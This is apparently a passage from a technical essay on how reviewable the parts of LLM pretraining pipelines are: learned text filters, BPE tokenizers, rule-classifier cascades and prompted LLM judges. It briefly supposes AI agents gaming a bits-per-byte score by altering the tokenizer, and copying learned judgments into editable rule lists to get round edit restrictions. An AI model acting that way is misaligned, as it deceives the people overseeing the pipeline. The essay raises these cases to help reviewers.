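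On five spam and sentiment tasks with 750 training examples, the method misclassified 16.4% of texts, against 26.0% for an older rule-learning program that used the same kind of word tests. On tables of data, it typically produced about 5 to 14 rules, few enough to read in one sitting. But Kumar and colleagues compared their text rules only with other readable methods, so we don't know how their accuracy compares with that of an opaque classifier. Their performance on web-page quality is also unknown. The weights are fitted, so a reviewer can read them but has no explanation for their values.

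Some written filters replace a learned component but still rely on an opaque one at an earlier step. *Essential-Web v1.0* selects mathematical pages with a short database query instead of a trained classifier. A model trained on those pages solved 21.3% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 26.4% for a model trained on the best classifier-based dataset. Datasets selected by similar queries outperformed existing ones for web code, science and medicine. The queries are easy to read, but they depend on labels for topic, reasoning and correctness that a half-billion-parameter model assigned to 23.6 billion pages.

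*Unlocking Latent Value* (Varshney, Lokegaonkar et al., 2026) used readable conditions of this kind, such as "completely evergreen", to recover useful pages that a combined quality score had ranked too low. The recovered pages were better training data for coding than the top-ranked pages. A network with 73 million parameters identified the evergreen pages.

### Dependence and legibility

Even a well-run replacement test measures how much a pipeline depends on a component, not how well anyone understands it. DataComp-LM's embedding classifier is easy to replace, because the written rules did about as well without it. But that result doesn't help a reviewer predict the classifier's decisions, which determine the pages the model learns from as long as the classifier runs.

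A readable component can also be hard to do without. Resiliparse extracts the text of web pages by written rules. When *DataComp-LM* replaced its output with ready-made text from the web archive Common Crawl, CORE fell 3.4 points, from 24.1 to 20.7, which is more than it fell without the fastText filter. Another parser, Trafilatura, scored 24.5, so a team that has it can easily replace Resiliparse. A team without Trafilatura would find Resiliparse hard to replace, even though its code is just as readable.

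How easily a component can be replaced therefore doesn't determine whether it is code, but it can be a reason to change the pipeline. If a written rule is an acceptable replacement, the team should install it and delete the trained file, because relabeling the file "code" doesn't help reviewers.

### Why replacement gets harder

A learned component may become harder to replace with a written rule over time, because people tune later steps to its output. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google called the general problem entanglement and summed it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In one of their examples, a model trained on a signal with a systematic error adjusts to the error, so correcting the signal can make the model perform worse.

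The same thing can happen with a learned text filter. Suppose the filter overrates forum posts and passes 20 billion tokens of them, when 10 billion would be best. The team finds that its models do better with half of the forum text and, without knowing why, adds a setting that discards the other half. Later, somebody replaces the filter with a rule that passes the right 10 billion tokens. The setting still discards half, so the model gets only 5 billion and its score drops. The rule looks like a poor substitute even though it is more accurate than the filter.

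Reflection's pipeline would be harder to adapt. It sorts English web pages into twenty tiers by classifier score, keeps the top nine and repeats the best pages about twice. Reflection chose this schedule through experiments with its own classifier. A rule that only keeps or drops pages doesn't produce tiers, so a team that switched to such a rule would also have to redesign the sampling step.

A later step can also make a filter matter less. In *DataComp-LM*, the filtered text beat RefinedWeb, a dataset made with written rules, by 6.0 points, but by only 3.0 once both included curated sources such as Wikipedia. (The two datasets also differ in other ways, such as text extraction, so the filter doesn't account for the whole gap.)

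Some dependent steps are hard to find. Sculley and colleagues warn of "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without the knowledge of the model's owners. *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (2026) describes the same problem among AI agents that use one another's intermediate results. An agent working on a pipeline could build a new step on a filter's stored scores without changing the filter's code. The inventory helps find such steps if every entry lists the scores its component reads.

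A team should therefore run the replacement test twice, first with the later steps unchanged and then with those steps retuned for the substitute. The first run shows how much worse the pipeline would perform if the component were switched off in an emergency, and the second shows how much worse it would perform if the component were removed permanently. Any change to a later step can make both results out of date.

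## Tokenizers

Later steps depend even more on a tokenizer than on a text filter, because a language model learns to process only its own tokenizer's output. The tokenizer replaces each token with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. The model learns a vector for each number and never receives the letters.

Tokenizers are hard to classify because they look like code. The rules are a plain text list, a short program applies them, and the same text always produces the same tokens. But a program, not a person, chose almost all of the rules by counting pairs of characters in sample text.

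### Byte-pair encoding on four words

*Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) calls byte-pair encoding (BPE) the de facto standard for language models. BPE starts from characters or bytes. It merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token, counts again, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a preset size.

Suppose the sample text contains "hat" five times, "that" four times, "than" three times and "path" twice. The first three merges are:

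| Merge | Most frequent pairs | New token | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h+a 12, a+t 11, t+h 9 | ha | ha·t, t·ha·t, t·ha·n, p·a·t·h |
| 2 | ha+t 9, t+ha 7, ha+n 3 | hat | hat, t·hat, t·ha·n, p·a·t·h |
| 3 | t+hat 4, t+ha 3, ha+n 3 | that | hat, that, t·ha·n, p·a·t·h |

The pair a+t starts as a close second in frequency but is never merged, because the first merge removes nine of its 11 occurrences.

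To tokenize a new word, the program splits it into letters and applies the merges in order. The word "thatch" goes from t·h·a·t·c·h to t·ha·t·c·h, then to t·hat·c·h, and ends as the three tokens that·c·h. The word "hand" becomes ha·n·d.

If the sample had two more copies of "path", a+t would occur 13 times and be merged first. None of the first three merges would then apply to "hand", which would stay as four letters. Few people would guess that from reading the sample, but anyone who has the sample can check a merge by counting pairs.

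### The splitting pattern

Before it counts anything, the tokenizer cuts the text into pieces that are roughly words, and no merge can cross from one piece to the next. A regular expression, a compact notation for patterns in text, decides where these cuts fall. A simplified one in Python is:

```python
re.findall(r" ?[A-Za-z]+|[0-9]{1,3}| ?[^A-Za-z0-9 ]+| +", text)
```

The pattern splits text into runs of letters, groups of up to three digits, runs of other symbols, and leftover spaces. A run of letters or symbols can include one space in front. The text "costs 1250 euros" becomes "costs", a space, "125", "0" and " euros". A reviewer can also find a mistake in the pattern and fix it with one edit. The letter é is not between A and Z, so the pattern cuts "café" into "caf" and "é", and no merge can rejoin them.

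The pre-tokenization pattern is ordinary code, but a reviewer has to check it together with the merge list. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes how the developers of StableLM2 reused an OpenAI tokenizer and added a rule that separates digits. The old tokens for multi-digit numbers stayed in the vocabulary, although the tokenizer should never produce them under the new rule.

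### The five criteria applied

A tokenizer's size does little to settle whether it is reviewable. Vocabularies run from 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 to 256,000 in Gemma, so at one entry a second a reviewer would need between nine hours and three days. Each word uses only a few merges, just as each web address uses only one line of a blocklist. But unlike the lines of a blocklist, merges build on one another. If someone deleted the second merge in the example, the third could not apply, and "that" would be split into t·ha·t.

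A merge list does well on **readable decision rule**. A patient reviewer could work out all the tokens for 20 unseen words and point to the merges responsible. But some published lists contain misleading lines. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu et al., 2024) reports groups of redundant merges in Llama 3's list, such as three ways to build "the" with a space in front. Only one of them can ever apply, and the others came from a conversion between file formats.

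By the test of **values fitted to data**, a tokenizer's merge list is a learned artifact with a few handwritten lines. Gemma's list begins with 1,395 merges of line breaks, tabs and spaces that someone apparently added by hand. Developers also copy lists from other tokenizers. The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer come from GPT-3.5's, and Meta added 27,744 of its own.

**Reproducibility** is easier to achieve for a BPE tokenizer than for a fastText filter, because BPE training only involves counting and takes little compute. Hayase and colleagues usually needed about ten minutes to train a tokenizer on 10 GB of text with 16 to 32 processors. The main obstacle is ties. After the third merge in the example, t+ha and ha+n both occur three times. If the program merges ha+n next, "hand" becomes han·d, but if it merges t+ha, "hand" stays as ha·n·d.

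When pairs are equally frequent, SentencePiece, a common tokenizer library, chooses the one that forms the shorter token. A program that took the first tied pair it found could produce a different list if somebody reordered the sample. For a related compression method, *Theoretical Analysis of Byte-Pair Encoding* (2024) constructs texts where the choice between tied pairs changes the compressed size in proportion to the text's length. In ordinary text, ties mostly affect rare pairs late in the list. With the same software and a fixed rule for ties, a rebuild should be bitwise identical.

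The software version can affect a tokenizer's output even when nobody rebuilds the list. Land and Bartolo found more than 200 tokens for spaces and line breaks that OLMo's tokenizer could no longer produce, although many of them had apparently appeared in training. They traced this partly to a change in a software library.

**Ease of replacement** depends on whether the model already exists. In *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025) trained a model that reads bytes and groups them by a written rule, cutting at spaces and similar characters. It averaged 57.1% on seven benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for a standard model with a BPE tokenizer and about the same computing budget. The model did slightly worse at predicting Chinese text, which has no spaces between words. So a written rule can replace a BPE tokenizer in a new English model, if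 the developers also redesign the network.

A model has learned its tokenizer's numbering, so changing the token list requires more training. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) converted a 27-billion-parameter model to read single bytes, which took about 10²¹ operations. The converted model kept most of the original's ability and got better at working with individual letters, but it ran more slowly.

The exact choice of merges may matter less. *What changes when you randomly choose BPE merge operations?* (2023) answers "Not much". But *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) cites later controlled studies in which the choice of tokenizer did affect accuracy and cost. It also warns that bits per byte, the usual score for comparing models with different tokenizers, is not entirely neutral. An agent that changes the tokenizer could therefore improve this score without making the model better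 at its tasks.

### Tokens that a model hardly saw

A reviewer who can predict how a tokenizer will split any text still can't tell from its token list how the model will handle each token. Willison (2023) linked to examples of GPT-4 failing to repeat the string " davidjl", which it turned into "jndl" or "jspb". The string has its own token, possibly because a Reddit user with a similar name had written 163,477 posts in a forum about counting. If the tokenizer was trained on those posts but the model's training data left most of them out, the model would have had little chance to learn what the token stands for.

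Land and Bartolo carried out the first systematic search for such under-trained tokens, across many open models. Their method has three steps:

1. Turn each token into text and tokenize that text again, to find tokens that the tokenizer never produces.
2. Rank the rest by the model's own parameters. In many models, the vector of an unused token shrinks towards zero during training. In others, it stays close to the vectors of tokens known to be unused.
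3. Take the most suspicious 2% and prompt the model to repeat each one. A token counts as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% on every prompt.

They typically confirmed that between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary was under-trained. To check the shortcut in the third step, they tested 49,575 of OLMo's tokens and found 191 under-trained ones. The shortcut had found 175 of these with only 993 tests.

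GPT-NeoX, Pythia and OLMo used essentially the same tokenizer, yet they had 10, 14 and 178 under-trained tokens, respectively. Reading the list of tokens could not have revealed this difference. GPT-NeoX was trained on the same dataset as the tokenizer, while OLMo was trained on different data.

Reviewers can find some faults by reading a tokenizer's vocabulary. The Yi model's vocabulary contains "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly", which suggests that a program mishandled the line breaks before those words. Land and Bartolo also traced several of StarCoder2's tokens to a single document showing how long a Java variable name can be. *From Where Words Come* (2026) found that 44% of StarCoder2's under-trained tokens came from variable names, and argues that large code repositories should have less influence on tokenizer training.

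The problem persists in current models. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, asked ten models to repeat, spell and count the characters in every token of their vocabularies. Between 11.9% and 19.5% of tokens failed at least one test. These figures are much higher than Land and Bartolo's, mainly because the tests are broader and can also catch words that a model uses correctly but whose letters it miscounts.

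Deleting the faulty entries was a poor repair. When *GlitchPatch* removed the merges behind them in two models, 37% and 41% of the faulty tokens recovered, but so many good tokens broke that total failures rose. In one model, removing "rastructure" split "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model then failed on a word it had handled before. *GlitchPatch* had more success with a table that leaves the list unchanged and replaces each faulty token with other tokens that spell the same text. This repaired 85% of the faulty tokens. The table is readable, but a program chose its entries by testing one particular model, so the table needs its own inventory entry.

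### What the list reveals about its training data

The order of the merges also contains information that no reader would notice. Hayase and colleagues were the first to use this order to infer the mixture of text a tokenizer was trained on. Each merge shows that one pair was at least as frequent as every other pair at that step, which limits the possible mixtures.

Suppose the sample was part prose and part computer code, with these invented counts per 1,000 pairs:

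| Pair | In prose | In code |
|---|---|---|
| Two spaces | 2 | 34 |
| t+h | 30 | 6 |
| Semicolon and line break | 0 | 20 |

Let x be the share of code. If the list begins with two spaces, then:

2(1 − x) + 34x ≥ 30(1 − x) + 6x, so x ≥ 0.5

If t+h comes next, ahead of the semicolon pair, then:

30(1 − x) + 6x ≥ 20x, so x ≤ 0.68

These two merges narrow the share of code to between 50% and 68%, and a real merge list contains thousands more. Some of the inequalities conflict because the counts come from other text of the same kind, so the program looks for the mixture that violates them least.

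Hayase and colleagues tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures, 100 for each setting. With five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points, compared with 20 for guessing. With five kinds of mostly English text, such as books and web pages, it was about 1.3 points. They then estimated that GPT-3.5's tokenizer was trained on 63% code and GPT-4o's on 39% text in languages other than English. These estimates are less certain because nobody outside OpenAI can check them against the original text. In a test with ten languages, the typical error rose from about 0.015 points to 1.7 when pairs were counted in Wikipedia articles but the tokenizer had been trained on web pages.

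Later work tested whether a tokenizer's sample included a particular website. Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, scored websites by how many of their distinctive strings had become tokens. With a vocabulary of 200,000, a website from the sample outscored one from outside it 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, raised this to 87.5% by giving more weight to rare tokens. The order of the merges barely helped with this task. Jain and colleagues also tried several defences, such as removing rare tokens, but tokenizers of that vocabulary size still leaked information under all of them.

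*Train It and Forget It* (2025) reports that a tokenizer can run on its vocabulary alone, so developers could publish the vocabulary without the merge list. This would hide the merge order if they also shuffled the token numbers, but the vocabulary would still contain the rare tokens.

A reviewer can use this leak to check whether a tokenizer's stated origin is plausible. For example, Hayase and colleagues estimated that books made up 23% of the text used to train Llama's tokenizer, although Meta reported 4.5% for the model's training data. They suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture of text than the model.

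### When the network learns where to cut

Some newer models have no merge list and instead group bytes into chunks as they read them. In the Byte Latent Transformer (2024), a small, separately trained model estimates how hard the next byte is to predict, and a new chunk starts where the difficulty is high. H-Net, from Hwang and colleagues, learns where to place chunk boundaries together with the rest of the model.

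H-Net first passes the bytes through a small network that gives each one a vector. It then multiplies the current byte's vector and the previous byte's vector by two learned tables of numbers and compares the results, q and k:

p = ½ (1 − cos(q, k))

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. H-Net starts a new chunk when p is at least 0.5. A cosine of −0.4 gives p = 0.7, so H-Net starts a new chunk, while a cosine of 0.2 gives p = 0.4, so it does not.

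The formula fits on one line, but roughly 27 million learned numbers determine q and k in the version with one level of chunks. The result also depends on the earlier text, so H-Net may cut the same word differently in two sentences. A reviewer can trace a strange BPE split to a line in the list, which is not possible with H-Net. Hwang and colleagues published pictures of H-Net's cuts, which fall mostly at spaces, though "such as" sometimes stays together. A reviewer can learn the general pattern from these pictures but cannot predict the exceptions.

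Neitemeier, Serra and colleagues (2026) write in *SOMBRERO* that it is difficult to measure or steer where such models cut. To score the cuts, they divide the average difficulty of predicting a chunk's first byte by the average for all bytes. If these are 3 bits and 1 bit, the score is 3, so the cuts tend to fall where the next byte is hard to predict. The score does not assess individual cuts. Changing one setting can also move cuts throughout the text. In *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026), raising the target chunk size during training made the network cut more selectively.

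Learned cuts don't always improve on a written rule. H-Net averaged 56.2% on the seven benchmarks with one level of chunks and 58.2% with two, compared with 57.1% for a written rule that cuts at spaces. The two-level version was about as good as the written rule at predicting computer code and clearly better at predicting Chinese. A team working mainly in English would therefore gain only about one point by replacing a readable rule with learned cuts.

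*Bolmo* (2025) removes the merge lists from existing models by converting them into byte-level ones with little extra training. The converted models also learn where to divide text into chunks. The models in *One Byte, One Token* and *Byte Language Models* (2026) process every byte separately, without chunks. This also removes the merge list, but leaves a rule that anyone can apply, one token per byte.

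### A verdict for each part

A reviewer can use a tokenizer's merge list to predict its tokens, but can't tell from the list alone why each merge was chosen. Confirming that each pair was the most frequent at its step requires the sample text the list was built from, and even then the count doesn't show that the token helps the model. An agent that wants a different list should propose a change to the training script or the sample and rebuild the list, because editing single merges can break the tokenization of words that depend on them.

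| Part | Verdict | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Program that applies the merges | Code | Library version |
| Splitting pattern | Code | Old tokens that a new pattern makes unreachable |
| Tokens and merges added by hand | Code | Whether the tokenizer can produce each one |
| Merge list | Legible but unexplained | Sample text, rule for ties, an identical rebuild, and under-trained tokens in the finished model |
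| Vocabulary size | Legible but unexplained | Results for a larger and a smaller size |
| Written rule for bytes, such as one token per byte or cuts at spaces | Code | Languages without spaces, and the cost of longer sequences |
| Cuts chosen by a separate model or inside the network | Opaque | Behaviour on each language and type of text |

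## Chains of hand-written rules and learned classifiers

Most text filters are part of a cascade, a chain in which each stage receives only the documents that earlier stages passed. Some stages are hand-written rules and others are trained classifiers. A team can label each stage separately, as with the parts of a tokenizer, but the labels don't show how much of the finished dataset a reviewer could account for, because that depends on how the stages are joined.

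### One rule and one classifier

Suppose a pipeline starts with 1,000,000 documents. A hand-written rule, such as a limit on the share of symbols in a page, drops half of them. A fastText classifier, which averages learned scores for words, then keeps 10% of the rest, so 50,000 documents remain.

A reviewer who reads only the rule can explain why it dropped 500,000 documents, which is half of the chain's decisions. The reviewer can't explain why any of the 50,000 documents in the output were kept, because they also had to pass the classifier. Any one stage can drop a document, but a document stays only if every stage passes it, so a reviewer can't fully explain why a document was kept if any stage is opaque.

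The team could instead run the classifier first and use the rule as a veto, or run both on every document and drop whatever either one rejects. Assume that the classifier uses a fixed threshold and passes 10% of documents whether or not the rule would drop them. All three arrangements then keep the same 50,000 documents, but their logs look different:

| Arrangement | Documents the classifier scores | Dropped by rule only | Dropped by classifier only | Dropped by both |
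|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule first | 500,000 | 500,000 | 450,000 | – |
| Classifier first, rule as veto | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 900,000 | – |
| Either may drop | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 450,000 | 450,000 |

When the classifier runs first, the log attributes only 50,000 drops to the rule, or 5% of the decisions, even though the rule would have dropped the same 500,000 documents whatever the classifier did. The log shows only which step dropped each document, so the team has to run a rule on the whole collection to measure how much it explains.

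The order changes the output if the classifier keeps a fixed share of documents. If the classifier runs first, it keeps the top 10% of the full million, which is 100,000 documents. If the rule then passes all of them, the output is twice as large as when the rule runs first.

The rule can also decide which documents reach the classifier. The rule keeps documents that don't match the pattern, and the classifier judges only those that match. With the same numbers, the rule keeps 500,000 documents, and the classifier keeps 50,000 of the others. A reviewer can now explain why most of the 550,000 documents in the output were kept, but not why any of the other 450,000 were dropped.

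### Two measures

Call a document settled if the readable stages fix its outcome whatever the opaque stages do. The two measures are then:

readable share of decisions = settled documents / all documents

readable share of output = settled documents in the output / all documents in the output

When the rule comes first, these shares are 50% (500,000 / 1,000,000) and 0% (0 / 50,000). When the rule decides which documents reach the classifier, they are 50% and 91% (500,000 / 550,000).

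The share of decisions measures how much of the filtering a reviewer can check by reading. The share of output is the right measure of what a model will learn from, because training uses only the documents that stay. A team worried that a filter excludes a subject can calculate the same fraction for the dropped documents. It is 500,000 / 950,000, or 53%, with the rule first, and zero when the rule only chooses what the classifier will judge.

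The share of decisions is easy to inflate. If somebody adds a million blank pages to the collection and a rule that drops them, the share rises from 50% to 75% although the output hasn't changed. The share of output is harder to inflate this way, but it should count a document several times if the pipeline repeats that document in training.

Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, use a measure like the share of decisions. A hybrid model has a gate that sends each input either to an interpretable model or to a black box. In one of their examples, two written conditions about a person's age, sex and earlier crimes lead directly to a "yes", and the black box decides everyone else's case. They define transparency as the share of inputs that the interpretable part handles:

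C = P(x ∈ Ω)

Here x is an input and Ω is the set of inputs that go to the interpretable part. *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018) had already defined transparency this way, as a percentage of the data.

In the worked example, transparency is 50% both when the rule runs first and when the rule chooses what the classifier will judge. Transparency is a sensible measure for a model that makes predictions about people, since a "yes" and a "no" both matter to the person concerned. In a text filter, however, only the kept documents are used to train a model. A team that reported 50% transparency for the rule-first chain would hide that nobody can explain why any of its training text was kept.

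Models that give identical answers can also differ in transparency, depending on how they are built. Ferry and colleagues illustrate this with four hybrid models whose interpretable parts handle different regions. In their experiments, partly transparent hybrid models could match the accuracy of a black box used alone, and sometimes exceed it.

### Stage-by-stage numbers from real cascades

*DataComp-LM* built its final dataset with the rules first and the fastText filter last:

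| Stage | Share of original documents left | Share dropped at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning rules | 19.9% | 80.1% |
| Removal of duplicates | 13.7% | 6.2% |
| fastText filter | 1.4% | 12.3% |

The original pool held 200 billion documents, so about 2.8 billion remained. If the cleaning and deduplication stages were entirely readable, the readable share of decisions would be 86.3%. The true share is lower, because the pipeline also used a trained fastText model to detect languages. The readable share of output is zero, because every remaining document had to pass the quality filter.

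Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) extended this arrangement to other languages in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*. They started from FineWeb-2, a web collection filtered mainly by written rules, and trained separate classifiers for 20 languages. They then kept only the highest-scoring documents, about 10% in their main comparison. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on these documents matched the MMLU score of one trained on the original data, with as little as 15% of the training tokens.

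Messmer and colleagues drew their examples of ordinary text from FineWeb-2, so the classifiers learned from pages that had already passed the rules. If somebody later relaxes a rule, the classifiers will receive kinds of pages that were missing from their training examples. A reviewer can read the changed rule but can't predict what the classifiers will do with those pages.

If the rule in the worked example dropped 400,000 documents instead of 500,000, the classifier would receive 600,000 and, if it keeps the top 10%, pass 60,000. Depending on their scores, none or all of those 60,000 could come from the 100,000 newly admitted documents, so an edit to one readable line could replace the entire output. With a fixed threshold, the original 50,000 would still pass, but nobody could tell from the edit how many of the new documents would pass too.

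#### Classifiers that decide where the rules apply

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CC* uses learned classifiers to decide which documents the hand-written rules apply to. After language detection and deduplication, three classifiers rank every document. The pipeline converts each ranking to a score from 0 to 19, with about 5% of documents at each score, and keeps each document's highest score. Documents that rank as high quality skip the hand-written rules, while the others must pass them.

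A document gets the top score of 19 if any one of the three classifiers approves it. The share of documents with that score could range from 5%, if the classifiers always agreed, to 15%, if they never did. The top group holds 12.6% of the tokens, which suggests little agreement, although token share is only a rough guide to document share. In a separate test on one web crawl, only 10.1% of the documents rated highly by DataComp-LM's classifier or the one for FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages, were rated highly by both.

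NVIDIA's researchers exempted these documents because the usual filters had removed 18.1% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly. That figure alone doesn't show that the filters were wrong, since a classifier decided what counted as good. Better evidence comes from training 8-billion-parameter models on differently filtered versions of the same text:

| Documents that the usual filters check | MMLU | Average of other benchmarks |
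|---|---|---|
| All | 54.1 | 60.9 |
| None | 55.5 | 60.3 |
| Only those with lower classifier ratings | 57.5 | 60.6 |

Exempting the highly rated documents helped on MMLU but made little difference elsewhere, so the evidence for the exemption comes mostly from one benchmark. The drawback for reviewers is clearer, as they can read a written rule but can't tell from it which documents it will apply to. Even the filters that *Nemotron-CC* calls heuristic include one based on a small language model trained on Wikipedia and books. The developers want to move further towards "a more learned flywheel" in which better models select better data for the next models.

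#### A blocklist that chooses what the classifier judges

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, wanted to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model. They wrote a program that looks for 6,178 technical terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay, and the rest go to a classifier built on ModernBERT, a newer version of BERT. (One passage describes the trigger as "more than two" terms, so a reader would have to check the code to know what happens to a document with exactly two.)

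When they used both stages on the data for a second, shorter phase of training, the results were:

| Outcome | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| Kept without reaching the classifier | 90.64% |
| Kept by the classifier | 4.40% |
| Dropped by the classifier | 4.96% |

Readable rules made about 91% of the decisions and approved about 95% of the output (90.64 / 95.04). The second figure falls to about 91% if it includes the documents the researchers added to replace the dropped ones, all of which the classifier approved. Both figures are high, but the filter is meant to drop dangerous text, and the classifier made the final decision on every drop.

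Those drops also depend heavily on the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues dropped any document with a classifier score above 0.0105. When they raised the threshold to 0.5 in another version, the share of documents dropped in this phase fell to 2.02%.

### Opacity passed on through training

An opaque model can influence a pipeline without running in it, as with Olmo 3's topic classifier. FineWeb-Edu's classifier learned from Llama 3's ratings of about 460,000 web pages, so its parameters reflect Llama 3's judgments about which pages are educational. The prompt asked Llama 3 to justify each rating briefly, but the classifier learned only from the scores. If Llama 3 tended to underrate recipes, the classifier would probably learn to do the same, even though neither its program nor the rating instructions mentioned recipes.

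An experiment in *Nemotron-CC* shows how much the choice of labelling model can matter. NVIDIA's researchers had two models, Mistral 8x22B and Nemotron-4 340B, rate the same 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5. They then trained a small classifier of the same type on each set of ratings. The classifier trained on Mistral's ratings put 9% of tokens in the high-quality group, and the one trained on Nemotron's put 14%. Language models trained on the two selections scored 46.9% and 54.0%, respectively, on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Some of the difference may come from chance or from where the researchers set the score cutoffs.

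The researchers left FineWeb-Edu's classifier out of their final three classifiers because of the licence on Llama 3's output, but the two they trained themselves still depended on other language models' judgments.

The ModernBERT classifier in *Deep Ignorance* was trained on 198,184 examples. About 37% were scientific papers with labels from an expert-made benchmark, 32% were papers that a small Llama model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles, and 30% were web pages labelled by a larger one. All of the web pages had triggered the blocklist, so the hand-written stage helped determine what the learned stage was trained on.

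A model also supplied the blocklist, which looks hand-written. Llama 3.3 70B extracted terms from 15,231 papers on sensitive topics, then checked whether each term was relevant. O'Brien and colleagues kept a term only if sensitive papers made up at least 40% of its occurrences in their two sets of papers, and they chose the 40% limit by search. For example, a term that appeared in 30 sensitive papers and 45 general biology papers would have a share of 30/75, exactly 40%, and would stay on the list. One more general paper would lower the share to 39.5% and remove the term.

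Such a list is a learned artifact even though it works as a written rule. A reviewer can predict which documents it will flag, but may not be able to explain why a term as broad as "bioinformatics" is on it. Mixture weights produced by a search are similarly readable but unexplained.

The same is true of a keyword list taken from a classifier. A team might find the 100 words with the lowest scores in a fastText filter, write a rule that drops any page containing one of them, and delete the filter. No trained file remains, and a reviewer can work out the result for any page. But the words still came from the filter's training examples, and a word may be on the list only because of the pages it appeared on. If agents may edit rules but not trained files, the team should ask where every new list came from, since an agent could use a list to copy learned judgments into the code.

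Hybrid models can have the same problem. Ferry and colleagues found that all the leading methods trained the black box first and then fitted the interpretable rules around it. The program that chose the rules had the black box's predictions, so a reader who can follow every rule may still need the black box to explain why the program chose those rules.

### What a written veto can guarantee

A defender of cascades could object that an opaque classifier does little harm if a strict written veto limits what it can let through. This is partly right. Let R be the set of documents that the rule passes and C the set that the classifier passes. The output is:

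K = R ∩ C

K always lies inside R, so no document that the rule forbids can enter the output, even if someone tampers with the classifier. A reviewer can confirm this by reading the rule and checking that the pipeline applies it to every document.

The guarantee covers only the text that the rule checked. In *Nemotron-CC*, low-quality documents pass the usual filters, and then a language model, Mistral NeMo 12B, rewrites them. A forbidden phrase could appear in the rewritten version even if it was absent from the original. To extend the guarantee to the training text, the team would have to run the veto again after rewriting.

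A veto also can't control which of the permitted documents stay. In the worked example, the classifier selects 50,000 documents from the 500,000 that the rule allows. It could drop all 40,000 on one subject without breaking the rule, or fill the whole output with documents on another. To prevent such an exclusion, the team needs a written rule that keeps certain documents whatever the classifier outputs. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* works this way for documents with fewer than two terms. If a team uses both a veto and a rule that keeps documents, the classifier selects only among the documents that neither covers.

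Even a veto that works perfectly guarantees only what it checks. *DataComp-LM* removed pages whose web addresses were on ban lists, but warns that the lists may still let harmful content in. The same content can appear at an unlisted address.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested their blocklist as a strict veto that dropped every flagged document without using the classifier. In tests on labelled documents, it caught about 98% of those on sensitive topics but also flagged many harmless ones. When the test set included web pages labelled by a Llama model, only 44% of the flagged documents were on a sensitive topic.

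They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models and tested them on multiple-choice questions about related biology, leaving out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Filter | Related biology | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 56.1% |
| Strict veto throughout | 35.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict veto, then blocklist and classifier in the second phase | 34.0% | 57.9% |

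The strict veto kept flagged documents out of the training data, but the model still did better than guessing. Using the classifier in the second phase didn't increase its score on these questions. Most of the improvement on the four general tests came from one of them, so it is weak evidence that the classifier preserved useful knowledge. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, which a veto on training data can't prevent.

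## Prompts for language-model judges

A prompted judge combines its instructions and model in a single component, whereas a cascade keeps its written rules and trained classifiers in separate stages. Because the instructions are readable, a team may wrongly label the whole judge "code" and let agents edit it.

*DataComp-LM* tested a judge of this kind, AskLLM, before settling on fastText, and its appendix contains the full prompt. The prompt is about 80 words long and lists four questions about a piece of text. Is it well structured, or does it contain useful examples? Does it offer insights, facts or relevant information? Does it teach open-ended tasks, such as writing letters or poems? Is it free from harmful content? The model should answer "yes" if "most criteria are met" and "no" otherwise.

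The filter scores a document in three steps:

1. A program keeps the first 1,024 tokens of the document. If it cuts anything, it adds a note that the rest is missing.
2. It inserts this text into the prompt and passes the result to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a language model with about 7 billion parameters.
3. The model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The program adds the probabilities of "Yes" and "yes", and the sum is the document's score.

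Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55, "Yes" 0.10 and "no" 0.30. The score is 0.55 + 0.10 = 0.65, which favours keeping the document.

The cut at 1,024 tokens can also affect the score. In a sample of web pages that *DataComp-LM* measured, the extracted text averaged 1,329 tokens per page, so the cut would remove at least a fifth of the text. A page that opens well but ends in spam could therefore pass.

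### The four parts of a judge

| Part | In AskLLM | Can a reviewer read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, with the code that fills it in | Four questions, an instruction and the 1,024-token cut | Yes |
| Model | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | No |
| Decoding settings | Probabilities for one token, with no random choice | Yes |
| Output parser | Adds the probabilities of "Yes" and "yes" | Yes |

Decoding settings control how a program turns a model's probabilities into text. AskLLM hardly needs them because it never writes anything. Many judges do write out a verdict, and the program picks each token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature makes this choice more or less random. Suppose "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers and the model gives them raw scores of 2 and 1. At temperature T, the probability of "yes" is:

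P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1/T))

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes one number in a settings file, but it would cut this judge's chance of rejecting the same page from 27% to 12%.

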